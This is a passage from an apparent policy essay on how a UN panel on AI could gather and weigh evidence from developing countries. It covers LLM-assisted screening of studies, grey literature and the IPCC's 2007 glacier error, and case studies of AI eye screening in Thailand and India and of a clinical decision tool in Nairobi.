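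The zero in the last column means much less, because nobody searched in Arabic. A good map distinguishes between cells where a search found nothing and cells that no search covered. Counts can also mislead in other ways. The 21 Latin American studies might all be about Colombia, or several might use the same dataset.

No evidence gap map of AI's effects across developing countries seems to be in wide use. The UN Panel cites an evidence map in its Preliminary Report, but that map covers climate change, food and health. A map for AI could start with health or education, where trials already exist, and the Panel could add to it each year.

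### Can language models screen and translate the studies?

Language models can now do much of the screening, at least in English and in medicine. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested a system called otto-SR against pairs of human reviewers. The system kept 96.7% of the relevant studies, compared with 81.7% for the humans, and the two were about equally good at rejecting irrelevant ones. If the 88 studies in the benefits example were screened with similar error rates, the system would wrongly reject about three of them and the human reviewers about 16.

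Cao and colleagues also used the system to repeat and update 12 reviews of health research by the organisation Cochrane. This took two days, and they estimated that the same work would normally take one person about 12 years. In a typical review, the system found two eligible studies that the original authors had probably missed.

These results weaken the argument that a careful search is too slow for an annual assessment. But medical trials are easier to screen than most research on AI and society, because their abstracts follow a standard format that includes the treatment and the participants. A Senegalese article on "digital governance of social assistance" may not mention in its abstract that it evaluates an algorithm.

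Evidence on other languages is older and less encouraging. *Can large language models replace humans in systematic reviews?* (Khraisha, Put and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on journal articles and unpublished reports in several languages. Adjusted for chance agreement, its screening ranged from useless to moderately good, depending on the language and the stage of the review. But with the most reliable prompts, it screened full texts almost perfectly. Current models are much more capable than GPT-4, so a team should run its own test in each language before relying on either result.

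In such a test, the team needs to know what share of the relevant studies the model keeps. Overall accuracy is the wrong measure, because a model that rejects everything is 99% accurate if only 30 of 3,000 Spanish records are relevant.

Checking a random sample of the records the model rejected can miss many relevant studies. If a reader checks 300 and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%, by a rule of thumb that divides 3 by the number checked. Among 3,000 rejected records, that would be up to 30 relevant studies, possibly more than the model kept. A better check is to mix known relevant studies in every language into the records before screening and count how many the model keeps. If it keeps 19 of 20 in English but 13 of 20 in French, people should screen the French records.

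Translation needs its own checks. The UN Panel reports that machine translation has rendered the Tigrinya word for "smallpox" as "syphilis" and the word for "gonorrhoea" as "diabetes". A review of diabetes tools that relied on such a translation could include a gonorrhoea study without anyone noticing. Checking every translated abstract would cost too much, but a fluent reader should check the original text of each study that supports a finding, particularly its numbers, negations and technical terms.

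Cochrane and three other organisations that set standards for reviews issued a joint position on AI in November 2025. They hold authors responsible for their reviews whether or not they used AI, and ask them to report any use in which AI made or suggested a judgement. The UN Panel writes in its executive summary that AI-assisted screening may have cut workloads by about 60% in some research settings. The figure probably comes from a 2024 paper in a dentistry journal, which the Panel lists in its references. In the account of its own work, the Panel doesn't say whether it used such tools.

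Screening only sorts the records that a search has retrieved, so if the team never searched SciELO, even a perfect screening model will not find papers that appear only there.

### Who answers a call for evidence?

Some studies aren't in any index, and the assessment team can only get them by asking. An open call lets people the team doesn't know send in their work. IPBES, the biodiversity body, uses online calls to collect Indigenous and local knowledge, and holds workshops where community members can comment on its assessments.

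The UN has already asked the public for input on AI, but not for studies to use in the Panel's assessment. Its Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies invited contributions to the first Global Dialogue until 30 April 2026. CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies opens call for input*, a notice from a civil society project, says the Office encouraged people to share experiences, policy approaches and recommendations. IISD's *UN Calls for Inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance* says the contributions were meant to inform the governments' meeting in Geneva. A hospital in Lusaka with an unpublished evaluation of a chatbot might reasonably have thought the call did not apply to it.

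An earlier UN consultation, on the design of the Panel, gives some idea of who responds. One response came from members of the Global Digital Justice Forum, including the Indian organisation IT for Change. CADE's *Global Digital Justice Forum urges rights-based, independent and inclusive design* reports that they asked for transparent governance and the exclusion of industry-backed participants. Another response came from the Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence, part of the UN's Internet Governance Forum (IGF). Its members drafted the answers together, sent them to the IGF's advisory group and then held a further round of comments.

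Both responses came from organised networks that follow UN processes and have people who can write a submission, though two responses are too few to show who usually answers. A statistician in a welfare ministry has useful data but may never see the call, may need permission to reply and gains nothing from replying.

A call for evidence can reduce these obstacles by asking for documents instead of opinions. A short form could request a link or file, the country, the date, the number of people studied and who paid for the work. The team should accept any language it can translate and check, and leave the form open for at least two months. It should also write directly to ministries, statistical offices and universities in the countries where its map shows the least research. Publishing a list of what arrived, with a line on how the team used each item, would give people a reason to reply next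 time.

Open calls also attract companies that want to promote their products, and these companies can usually produce a polished case study faster than a ministry can clear an evaluation for release. Asking who funded the work helps to identify such submissions, but someone still has to judge them.

Regional consultations reach people who would not fill in a form. A two-day meeting in Dakar, in French, could bring together officials from several countries who know which pilot projects failed and why. Failed projects are otherwise hard to find, because few people write papers about them. These meetings cost more than a web page, and the host usually decides whom to invite, so an assessment team should treat what it hears as leads to documents and further interviews, and not count agreement among participants as evidence.

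### What has the UN Panel set up since June 2026?

In the June briefing, Bengio raised the possibility of "a mechanism for consultations with experts and stakeholders beyond the immediate panel", according to UN Transcripts. The Panel does not appear to have announced one by early December.

In the Preliminary Report, the UN Panel promised "structured consultations" with the scientific community, but the only concrete next steps it listed were to publish thematic briefs and take account of the outcomes of the Global Dialogue. The UN says in its FAQ that more information about consultation will appear on the Panel's website, but it gives no address or form for submitting a study.

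The November brief on AI capacity uses examples from several regions. UNIN mentions national training programmes, shared computing and locally developed language resources, but does not say how the Panel found them. Members may well have consulted colleagues in those regions, but any consultation was informal, and researchers outside their networks had no obvious way to take part.

The Preliminary Report gives no search method either, and its reference list suggests that the members did not keep a shared log of their searches. One volume of results from PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, appears three times within four entries, and a paper on chatbots that flatter users appears twice in a row. The working groups probably compiled their sources separately and merged the lists at the end. The repeats are harmless, but a shared log would have revealed both them and the languages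 and indexes that nobody had searched.

If the Panel opened a two-month call for evidence in early January, it would close in early March, leaving some weeks to read the submissions before the next annual report in May 2027. There probably isn't enough time for a full search on every subject, but the Panel could do one or two, such as AI in clinics or in benefits systems, and publish the search logs with the report.

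## When can sources outside peer-reviewed journals count as evidence?

Sources outside peer-reviewed journals can count as evidence if assessors can find out who produced them and how, and if they use each one only for claims it can support. Librarians call most such sources grey literature, which includes official reports and data, audits, theses, and reports by companies and campaign groups.

Much of what people know about AI in developing countries never appears in a journal. In the Indian state of Telangana, officials used the Samagra Vedika software when they cancelled families' food-ration cards. India's Supreme Court ordered the state to recheck cancelled cards, and Al Jazeera reported in 2024 that the rechecks had found thousands of these families eligible. An assessment limited to journals could easily have missed this case. A team that uses court orders and news reports still has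 to decide how far to trust them.

### How a false date entered an IPCC report

The IPCC learned the risks of grey literature from a mistake in its 2007 report. In the volume on the impacts of climate change, it called the likelihood of Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 "very high" if warming continued at its current rate. No peer-reviewed study supported that date. The IPCC also predicted that the glaciers would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year, although they covered only about 33,000.

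Banerjee and Collins (2010), in *Anatomy of IPCC's Mistake on Himalayan Glaciers and Year 2035*, traced the passage back through its sources:

1. In 1996 the glaciologist V. M. Kotlyakov wrote that all the glaciers outside the polar regions would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2350.
2. In April 1999 the Indian environmental magazine *Down to Earth* published an article that applied these figures to the Himalaya and gave the year as 2035. It also attributed the 2035 prediction to an unpublished scientific report, which contains nothing like it.
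3. The IPCC's authors used almost the same words in their draft, with an almost identical table of glacier retreat.
4. A reviewer complained that the section had only one reference. The authors added two more, including a 2005 report by the conservation group WWF.

A shared arithmetic error shows that the IPCC's table came from the magazine. Both tables give one glacier's retreat as 135 metres a year instead of 23, because the magazine divided 2,840 metres by 21 years instead of 121. The WWF report has the correct rate and does not contain the 500,000 figure, so it cannot have been the source. Banerjee and Collins suspect that one author pasted in the magazine's text as working notes and another later added a reference that seemed to fit.

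Reviewers noticed several of the problems. One saw that the text predicted a total loss of the glaciers in one sentence and an 80% loss in the next. Another pointed out that a table of Himalayan glaciers could not show that they were retreating faster than glaciers elsewhere. The Japanese government twice questioned the likelihood. The authors replied to eight comments that they had revised the text, but in five cases they had changed nothing.

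The IPCC admitted the error in January 2010. Graham Cogley, a geographer who helped trace it, said in MIT Technology Review's *Climate change authority admits mistake* (2010) that the process had "gone spectacularly wrong". In March the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. The council produced its review, *Climate change assessments* (2010), under a $950,000 contract with the UN Environment Programme, one of the IPCC's two parent bodies.

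According to Carbon Brief's *Glaciergate a year on*, the council concluded that the IPCC had failed to apply its existing review procedures properly. The council did not recommend banning grey literature. Scientific American reported that the council found such material often relevant and appropriate, but wanted authors to evaluate it properly and flag it for readers. The IPCC tightened its rules in November 2011. Reason's *The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's Loose Relationship with Peer-Reviewed Science*, an opinion article critical of the IPCC, says an IPCC committee rejected the flags as "impractical".

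The IPCC could reasonably use Indian magazines and campaign groups as sources. WWF, for example, had the glacier's rate of retreat right when the IPCC had it wrong. But the IPCC apparently did not closely read the report it cited, and it did not look up Kotlyakov's paper, which gives the year 2350.

### What the IPCC's rules allow now

In its current procedures, the IPCC (2018) gives priority to peer-reviewed work but also accepts conference papers and reports from governments, companies, research institutes and international organisations. Authors must check the quality of every source before they use it. The IPCC says newspapers and magazines are generally not valid sources of scientific information, and it rules out blogs, social media, broadcasts and personal communications.

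If a source is not publicly or commercially available, IPCC authors must send a copy to the IPCC's staff. Reviewers can ask to see it while they check the draft, and the secretariat keeps it after publication in case someone reports an error. This procedure would work for an unpublished evaluation held by a ministry in Lilongwe, as long as the ministry agreed to share it. AI assessors also need to keep copies of public web pages, because companies can change or delete them.

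The IPCC requires only an English summary or abstract for a source in another language. Under the same rule, an audit office in Bogotá would not have to translate a 200-page report, and the assessment team could write the summary itself.

The IPCC also sets a deadline for new literature. For the sixth report, studies had to be accepted for publication about one to three months before the final draft was complete, according to an IPCC (2024) fact sheet. If the UN Panel announced a similar deadline, researchers outside its members' networks would know when to send in their work.

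The IPCC's procedure for correcting errors is less useful to researchers whose work the authors overlooked, because it covers only factual mistakes that the authors could have avoided at the time. A researcher in Kathmandu who finds that a report left out her study generally cannot use the procedure to have it added.

AI assessors could adopt most of these rules, but not the ban on blogs. AI companies and software engineers often publish important results on their blogs first, and sometimes nowhere else.

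### Company sources in the UN Panel's report

The UN Panel already uses a great deal of grey literature. Many of its references are preprints, which are papers that authors post online before peer review. Others come from companies and news agencies:

| Claim in the Preliminary Report | Source | What a reader should know |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code | A blog post by Google's chief executive | The source speaks for one company |
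| ChatGPT has nearly a billion weekly users | An OpenAI "company communication" | It accompanied a $110 billion funding round, and the reference has no link |
| Security fixes in the Firefox browser rose from 20–30 a month to 423 | A blog post by engineers at Mozilla, which makes Firefox | Firefox's code is public, so outsiders can inspect the fixes |
| AI needs an environment suited to local conditions | An article by the consultancy McKinsey | McKinsey sells advice on AI |
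| ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months | A Reuters article about an analyst's note | The figure is an outside estimate |

Some of these sources are quite good. Mozilla's engineers, for example, probably know better than anyone how many flaws they fixed. But the Panel misstated the increase in fixes as 1,000%, when a rise from 30 to 423 is more than 1,300%.

The Panel accepts evidence from campaign groups too. It cites the American Civil Liberties Union as its source for at least 14 wrongful arrests in the United States after police relied on facial recognition. The Panel would therefore struggle to justify rejecting an African research group's report only because no journal had reviewed it.

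One defence of company sources is that only the company has the data. Nobody outside Google can count how much of its code AI writes, so an assessor who rejects Google's figure has none. The same defence applies to many reports from developing countries. For example, the people who run a chatbot for Rwandan health workers may be the only ones with records of what the workers asked it. However, exclusive access also lets the owner of the data choose what to publish. The Panel warns that companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly receive the results that developers choose to share.

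It is more useful to ask whether a statement serves the interests of the person making it than whether the source has a reputation to lose. A company that reports a dangerous fault in its own model is more believable than one that reports a record score, and a ministry is more believable when it admits that a pilot project failed. A large company's reputation is not a reason to trust it over a small research group, which also has a reputation to lose and may depend on a single grant.

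The Panel has not published a list of the sources it rejected, so nobody outside the Panel can tell whether it has applied a double standard. Still, in future reports, assessors should ask the same questions of a company and a research group, even if the answers lead them to trust one more than the other.

### Six questions for any source

An assessor can evaluate most documents by asking about the author, method, access to data, interests, date and independent confirmation. The table below applies these questions to two of the Panel's health sources: the test of Sber's AI assistant and the paper on Mbaza RBC, the Rwandan chatbot.

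The Panel cites Scientific Computing World's *SberHealth’s GigaChat-powered AI health assistant displays high diagnostic accuracy in tests* for its statement that the assistant "has demonstrated" 93% accuracy, but the article's summary says "SBER claims" that figure. *GigaChat AI assistant achieves 93% accuracy in medical diagnoses* (Salmon, 2025) describes the test in more detail.

| Question | Sber's assistant | Mbaza RBC |
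|---|---|---|
| Who did the work? | The Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (AIRI) | P. M. Mastel and three co-authors |
| What method did they use? | Simulated conversations based on 30 published cases | An evaluation of a chatbot in use; the Panel reports only that health workers "responded positively" |
| What data could they see? | The system's answers, but no real patients in this test | Probably records from the chatbot's use |
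| What interests did they have? | AIRI helped to develop the assistant | They deployed the chatbot, judging by the paper's title |
| When did they report it? | August 2025 | 2025 |
| Has anyone independent confirmed it? | Salmon mentions no one | The Panel cites no one; the Kenyan study beside it tested support in English |

Sber's 93% means 28 correct diagnoses out of 30. With so few cases, the assistant's true accuracy on similar ones could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 98%, so the test does not show that it is better than the foreign product, which scored 85%. The two products probably were not tested on the same cases, because 85% is not a possible score on 30 cases (25 correct answers would be 83% and 26 would be 87%).

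The cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, so the model may have seen the answers during training, a problem the Panel describes elsewhere in its report. Some cases involved rare conditions such as Whipple disease. The Panel presents the result as accuracy in triage, which means deciding who needs care and how urgently, but a system that identifies a rare disease in a journal case can still send a child with pneumonia home.

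The Rwandan paper has some of the same weaknesses, since its authors also seem to have evaluated their own tool. But the Panel's health chapter makes only a modest claim about it, which a survey or interviews could support. Before making a stronger claim, an assessor could ask Mastel's team how many workers took part, how many of them answered and whether the chatbot changed any patient's treatment.

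The Panel could have used both sources if it had worded its claims carefully. For Sber, it could have written that an assistant correctly diagnosed 28 of 30 published cases in an exploratory test by one of its developers. For Rwanda, it could have written that health workers liked a tool in their own language and that its effect on patients remained unknown.

Assessors should not turn the six answers into a total score. A recent document by a respected author with full access to the data might score five out of six and still be no help because its method cannot answer the question. It would be better to record the main weakness in a few words and mark each grey source in the reference list. The IPCC committee may have found marking impractical, but the UN Panel's list is short enough to mark by hand.

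### Weak journals, official figures and campaign groups

Peer-reviewed sources need this appraisal too. *Peer Review* (2022), a scholarly chapter on the IPCC, describes peer review as variable in quality but still basic to the authority of science. The UN Panel cites a journal article for the claim that AI tools improved the monitoring of conflicts between people and wildlife by 65%, but does not say what the 65% measures. A park manager in Tanzania therefore cannot tell whether the tools found more elephants or found them sooner.

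Predatory journals charge authors a fee and publish their papers with little or no review. Some researchers use them because their universities reward the number of articles published. A predatory journal can look much like an honest local one with an old website, so assessors who excluded every unfamiliar journal would lose good studies from Indonesia or Nigeria. They could instead check whether the journal names its editors and explains its review process, and treat the article as grey literature if they still have doubts.

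Government figures may be impossible to check. Suppose a ministry says its fraud-detection software saved $40 million by stopping payments to 100,000 families. The figure counts as savings only if those families were not entitled to the money, and officials in Telangana have been wrong about this. An assessor should ask how many families appealed and how many won. If the ministry won't say, the assessor can still report the figure and attribute it to the ministry, but should not add it to a regional total or use it as the main support for a finding. Where critics of the government risk arrest, a lack of contrary reports does not confirm an official figure.

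Campaign groups and people who bring lawsuits have interests too, but they often document harms that nobody else records. In 2024, former Facebook content moderators who were suing Meta and its contractor in a Kenyan court filed medical reports showing that more than 140 of them had been diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder. These reports are serious evidence that such workers can become ill, but they cannot show what share of all moderators are ill, because people who sue are not a random sample. Similarly, a campaign group's list of people whom software wrongly refused benefits can show that such refusals happen, but an assessor would need an audit or a survey to say how common they are.

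### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Some useful knowledge is not in any document. IPBES, the biodiversity body, often faces this problem because Indigenous peoples and local communities may know a forest or fishery well without having published anything about it. Its *Approach to recognizing and working with indigenous and local knowledge* (2017) sets out how to work with them.

IPBES holds workshops with communities, which it calls dialogues, at several stages of an assessment. Participants can suggest questions and sources in early meetings, and they comment on drafts in later ones. For its assessment of the values of nature, IPBES held a third dialogue on the summary for policymakers. Reviewing the summary matters because it can leave out limits that the chapters state, as the UN Panel's summary did for health workers. Communities can also take part through contributing authors,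 online reviews of drafts and calls for contributions.

Participation requires free, prior and informed consent. According to BES-Net (2024), a network that supports national ecosystem assessments, "free" means that nobody pressures, intimidates or manipulates the participants. "Prior" means that they agree before the work begins, and "informed" means that they know how the authors will use what they say. BES-Net also suggests separate discussions for men and women where they hold different knowledge. People assessing AI could do the same when asking about phone scams in places where husbands control the family's phone.

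IPBES publishes reports of its dialogues, which authors can cite in their chapters. Participants can check whether a chapter reflects what they said. Reviewers can also read the reports, which avoids the main problem with personal communications, which the IPCC forbids as sources.

Authors can treat local knowledge as a separate kind of evidence rather than a weaker kind of science. BES-Net (2026) uses Malawi as a case study of the "multiple evidence base" approach, in which authors set local and scientific knowledge side by side and each community judges its own knowledge by its own standards. If fishers and biologists disagree about why a catch has fallen, authors can report both explanations.

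AI assessments could use dialogues with data workers, the people who label training data and check models' answers. The UN Panel lists the AI supply chain, including data collection and annotation, as needing more research. Workers in Nairobi or Manila could describe pay changes and instructions that their employers may not publish. Speakers of small languages could point out errors that a standard test would miss, such as a chatbot using a rude form of address for an older patient.

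The method would need some changes for data workers. Many Indigenous peoples have recognised leaders who can speak for the community, but data workers often have no elected representatives. Many data workers have also signed confidentiality agreements and could lose their jobs for speaking, so the organisers would have to get legal advice before the meeting and leave out names and identifying details.

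Personal experience of AI is also more limited as evidence than a community's experience of a forest or river it has watched for generations. A chatbot can change overnight without its users knowing. A speaker of Tigrinya can say that a translation is wrong, but not how often the system makes that mistake. Someone rejected by hiring software usually cannot see why. Assessors could use such accounts to decide what to test, then test enough examples to measure how common the problem is.

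Time is another difficulty, because the UN Panel has a report due every year. SwedBio, a Swedish programme on biodiversity and development, highlights research on IPBES's approach that stresses building trust and allowing for different time frames. The Panel could start with one group, such as data workers in East Africa, and meet them once before drafting to ask what is missing from the published evidence, and again to let them correct the draft. IPBES (2023) surveyed its own participants about communication, methods and consent, and the Panel could do the same before inviting a second group.

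## How can regional case studies support general conclusions?

Regional case studies can support a general conclusion if they cover the same questions in different places and include failed projects. A case study is a detailed account of one system, policy or event in its setting, such as a chatbot in a group of clinics. It may draw on interviews, records and the researchers' own observations. For many AI subjects in developing countries, an assessment team will find a few case studies and little else.

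### What one case can show

A single case can prove that something is possible. The wrongly cancelled ration cards in Telangana show that families can lose benefits they are entitled to when officials use such software. One case can also disprove a sweeping claim. A single rural clinic where an AI tool works well would refute the claim that AI tools don't work in rural clinics.

A good case study explains how something happened and under what conditions. A trial in several clinics might find that a tool had no effect on average. A researcher who spends a week in one of them may see that the nurses stopped using it because the connection failed every morning. Assessors can then check whether clinics elsewhere have the same problem.

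One case cannot show how common something is. The Telangana errors, for example, are not enough to estimate what share of the world's benefits systems make similar ones. A larger study of the same place doesn't help much, because records on a million people in one Indian state describe that state precisely but are still a single case if the question is about states in general.

### Why successes alone mislead

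People have good reasons to write about their successful projects and to keep quiet about their failed ones, so an assessment that invites case studies will mostly receive accounts of successes.

Suppose 100 clinics try the same AI tool, and care improves in 20 of them (the numbers are invented). Most of the clinics trained their nurses first:

| | Care improved | Care did not improve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
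| Nurses trained | 18 | 72 | 90 |
| Nurses not trained | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

If ten of the successful clinics and two of the others send in case studies, 83% of the cases the assessors receive are successes, although only 20% of all the clinics succeeded. The assessors may also notice that nine of the ten successful clinics trained their nurses, and conclude that training is the key. But the success rate was 20% whether or not clinics trained their nurses, which the assessors could only have discovered by studying the failures too.

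Scholars who studied fast-growing economies such as South Korea and Taiwan noticed that governments there repressed trade unions, and concluded that repression helped growth. When the political scientist Barbara Geddes looked at a wider range of developing countries, including slow-growing ones, in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990), the relationship largely disappeared.

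Assessors can reduce this bias by choosing cases for contrast:

- **Similar places, different results.** If two neighbouring districts use the same tool and only one benefits, there are few differences between them that could explain it.
- **Different places, same result.** If a tool fails for the same reason in a Thai town and a Kenyan city, the reason probably doesn't depend on anything peculiar to either.
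- **Hard and easy cases.** A tool that works in a clinic with poor electricity and few staff will probably work in better-equipped ones. A tool that fails in a well-funded teaching hospital is unlikely to do better in a village.

To choose in this way, assessors need to know which cases exist. They could ask a development bank for a list of every AI health project it has funded, then pick some at random. They could also invite teams to register case studies before the results are in, as medical researchers do with trials, so that assessors can see which studies never report their results.

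### A common protocol

Case studies are hard to combine if one reports the number of users, another reports accuracy and a third quotes a satisfied minister. An assessment could ask every contributor to cover the same points in two or three pages:

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Question | The general claim that the case tests |
| Reason for choice | How the authors found the case, and which others they considered |
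| System and users | The product, version and date; who uses it, in what language and with what training |
| Comparison | What happened before the system arrived, or in a similar place without it |
| Outcomes | Results for the people affected, as well as accuracy or number of users |
| Failures | Faults, complaints, and people who stopped using the system |
| Costs | Licences, equipment, staff time and repairs, and who pays when the pilot ends |
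| Local authors | Who in the country designed the study, analysed the data and wrote the text |
| Data terms | Who holds the data, who may reuse them and what participants agreed to |

Contributors should be free to answer "unknown". A ministry may have no comparison and no cost figures, but could still describe a failure that nobody else has reported. The form also needs an open section for anything that surprised contributors, because the most useful finding may be one that its designers did not expect.

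Costs matter more than their place in the table suggests. A donor often pays for the equipment and support staff in a pilot, so clinics may stop using a tool that worked well for a year when the grant ends. A health minister elsewhere needs to know whether the clinics kept using it once they had to pay for it themselves.

### Eye screening in Thailand and India

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and eventually cause blindness. Early treatment can save a patient's sight, but many patients live far from an eye specialist. Google developed software that grades photographs of the retina for this damage, called diabetic retinopathy, so that a clinic without a specialist can decide whom to refer. Researchers have studied the software in Thailand and India.

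*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* compares the software with human graders on 25,326 stored photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. The software detected 97% of the cases that needed a referral, while the human graders detected 74%. It was slightly worse at clearing patients who did not need a referral (96% against 98%).

The software was harder to use in clinics. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses who used it in eleven Thai clinics. In the first six months, it rejected 21% of 1,838 eye photographs as too poor to grade. Only two of the clinics had a screening room that staff could darken, which widens patients' pupils and makes the picture clearer. Each photograph could take 60 to 90 seconds to upload. At one clinic,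 a two-hour internet failure cut the number of patients screened that day from 200 to 100.

The project's rules added to the difficulty. A patient whose photograph the software rejected had to see a specialist, even if the nurse thought the eye looked healthy. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because a referral could mean a long journey to a hospital. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, Beede explains that the team later changed the rules so that a specialist would first review the photographs and the patient's medical records, which spared some patients an unnecessary journey.

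Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, studied the software's accuracy after it had screened more than 600,000 people in the state of Tamil Nadu. About every three months between January 2019 and July 2023, they drew a random sample of photographs, covering 4,537 patients at 45 sites in total. Three American eye specialists graded each photograph. The software detected 97.0% of severe cases and correctly ruled out severe disease in 96.4% of the other patients. It graded four severe cases as only moderate, but moderate cases were also referred, so all 146 patients with severe disease received a referral.

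That result is good, but with no misses among 146 patients, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 2%. For a broader group of sight-threatening conditions, which includes swelling at the centre of the retina, the software failed to refer 3.7% of patients. Brant and colleagues also left out photographs on which the three specialists could not agree. Those are probably the difficult ones, so the software may be somewhat less accurate in daily use.

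| | Thailand | Tamil Nadu, India |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Beede and colleagues | Brant and colleagues |
| Question | How do nurses and patients use the software? | Does the software grade photographs correctly? |
| Method | Observation and interviews | Specialists' grading of a random sample |
| Sites | 11 clinics | 45 eye centres, diabetes clinics and hospitals |
| Photographs the software rejected | 21% | 20.9% |
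| What followed a poor photograph | At first, referral to a specialist | Up to three photographs per eye, then drops to widen the pupils |
| Access to specialists | Often a distant hospital | By video at eye centres and in person at hospitals |
| Effect on patients' sight | Not measured | Not measured |

The software rejected almost the same share of photographs in both studies, so they do not show that it failed in Thailand and succeeded in India. Brant and colleagues also list a later Thai study, which followed patients in the national screening programme and found that the software detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases. The first two studies differ mainly in what the researchers looked at. Beede and colleagues found practical problems by watching people at work, while Brant and colleagues checked photographs and would not have noticed a slow upload or a patient who went home.

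The conditions differed in ways that probably mattered. At the eye centres in Tamil Nadu, technicians examined the patients and a specialist reviewed each case by video. A rejected photograph was therefore less of a problem there than in a Thai clinic where the next step was a trip to another town. Rejections and suspected moderate or severe cases together make up about 36% of the Indian sample. Retaking photographs would reduce that share, but a country with few specialists would still need a plan for many referrals.

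The software also rejected photographs of older Indian patients more often, at 32.5% for those over 60 and 14.9% for younger patients. Assessors could re-weight these rates to match the age mix of another population, as with the transportability formula. In a programme where half of the patients were over 60, they would expect the software to reject about 24% of photographs.

Results can also vary within one country. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* reports on house-to-house screening of 11,199 people in 20 regions of India. Field workers with little training used handheld cameras without widening patients' pupils, and the software detected only 72% of the cases that needed a referral. The software was a different product, however, so the study cannot show how much of the gap came from the software and how much from the cameras or the training.

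Together, the studies support the conclusion that software can grade retinal photographs accurately in at least two middle-income countries when the photographs are good enough. Whether screening helps patients depends on lighting, internet connections and the distance to a specialist. Cameras and connections have improved since 2019, so the details of the Thai study are out of date, but a planner in Laos or Zambia can still use it as a checklist. Chauhan, Vale and colleagues (2025) studied the practical side of screening in Indian primary care in *Reach and implementation of human and AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening models*.

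### What the UN Panel made of the two studies

The UN Panel cites both papers for one claim about India. It writes in the Preliminary Report that AI has helped screen over 600,000 people there, "saving thousands of at-risk patients from preventable blindness". It adds that an existing care network ensured that patients who needed follow-up treatment received it.

Brant and colleagues measured accuracy and referrals, so their findings support only the first part. They estimate that the software has referred at least 22,200 people with severe disease since 2019, but they did not report how many of these people saw a specialist, received treatment or kept their sight. The estimate is also a little high, because it applies the rate of severe disease among gradable photographs to all 600,000 people. Using the rate for the whole sample gives about 19,300.

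The claim may still be true. According to Brant and colleagues, half of untreated eyes with the most advanced disease go blind within five years, and treatment greatly reduces the risk. If most of the referred patients were treated, thousands may well have kept their sight. But some would have been diagnosed without the software, because eye specialists examined every patient at the hospitals in the study. To credit AI with saving anyone's sight, researchers would need to compare the patients it screened with similar patients it did not.

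Beede and colleagues' paper does not support any part of the claim, because they worked in Thailand and described obstacles. It would fit much better ten pages later, where the Panel writes, without a reference, that clinically validated tools can fail if nobody accounts for local infrastructure and socioeconomic factors.

The Panel also cites Brant and colleagues for the general claim that AI in health has brought measurable benefits where clinics had referral pathways and follow-up care, and where translation into local languages was reliable. Their paper is about photographs and does not cover translation. The claim is sensible, but one study of accuracy in one Indian state cannot establish it.

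A slightly longer version would have been more accurate and drawn on both papers. The Panel could have written that software in Tamil Nadu has screened more than 600,000 people and accurately identified those with severe disease, that its effect on blindness is unknown, and that Thai clinics using the same software struggled with poor photographs and slow connections.

### An AI consultation tool in Nairobi

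A case study can include a comparison. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom and colleagues, from the Kenyan company Penda Health and from OpenAI, compared clinicians who had a tool called AI Consult with clinicians who didn't. The study covered 39,849 patient visits in 15 of Penda's clinics in Nairobi. The tool ran in the background of the electronic patient record, checked the clinician's notes and decisions, and showed a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal meant the clinician should look at the advice before continuing.

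Doctors then reviewed the records of more than 5,000 of these visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. In the AI group, 3.8% of patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, but this difference could be due to chance.

Giving clinicians access to the tool was not enough to make it work well. At first, those with access left about as many serious (red) warnings unresolved as those without it, for whom the software recorded the warnings but did not show them. Penda then coached its staff, appointed colleagues to promote the tool and tracked how people used it. In the AI group, the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell from 35–40% to about 20%.

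Two features of the study limit how far its result extends. OpenAI, whose model powers the tool, helped write the study. Penda is a private company whose clinics already had electronic records, which many public clinics in Kenya lack. A team in rural Turkana could not install AI Consult without first changing how its clinics keep records.

The Nairobi case is useful next to the eye-screening studies because it has little in common with them. The Thai clinics used software that reads images, and the Nairobi clinics used a language model that reads notes. In both, accurate software was not enough, and managers had to adapt the rules or the daily work around it. When the same explanation holds in different places, assessors have better reason to expect it elsewhere, although they still can't say how many clinics would make the necessary changes.

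### Examples in the UN Panel's brief on capacity

The UN Panel's November 2026 thematic brief, *AI Capacity-Building*, also "showcases" regional examples, according to UNIN. Neither UNIN nor Xinhua mentions a project that failed or a method for choosing the examples. *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026), an article for the news site Medafrica Times, doesn't mention either one.

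Examples that show progress can support some of the brief's conclusions much better than others. The finding that countries can use existing systems, adapt open models or build their own only concerns what is possible, so one sound example of each route would be enough to support it. The same applies to the finding that countries can adapt language models at modest cost.

Other conclusions need to be tested against contrasting cases. Xinhua reports that the Panel considers results to depend on investment in data, computing, skills, workflows and institutions, whichever route a country takes. To test this, the Panel would need to look for countries that made these investments and gained little, or that skipped some of them and did well. The Panel also finds that data and their governance have the highest reuse value but currently attract the least investment. This finding compares types of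 spending, so a collection of national success stories cannot settle whether it is correct.

The oversight figures that Boechat quotes cover members of the OECD, most of which are rich, so they are weak evidence about oversight in Morocco or Nepal. Among OECD members, 83% have a body responsible for AI governance in the public sector, but only 39% require a risk assessment before a system goes into use.

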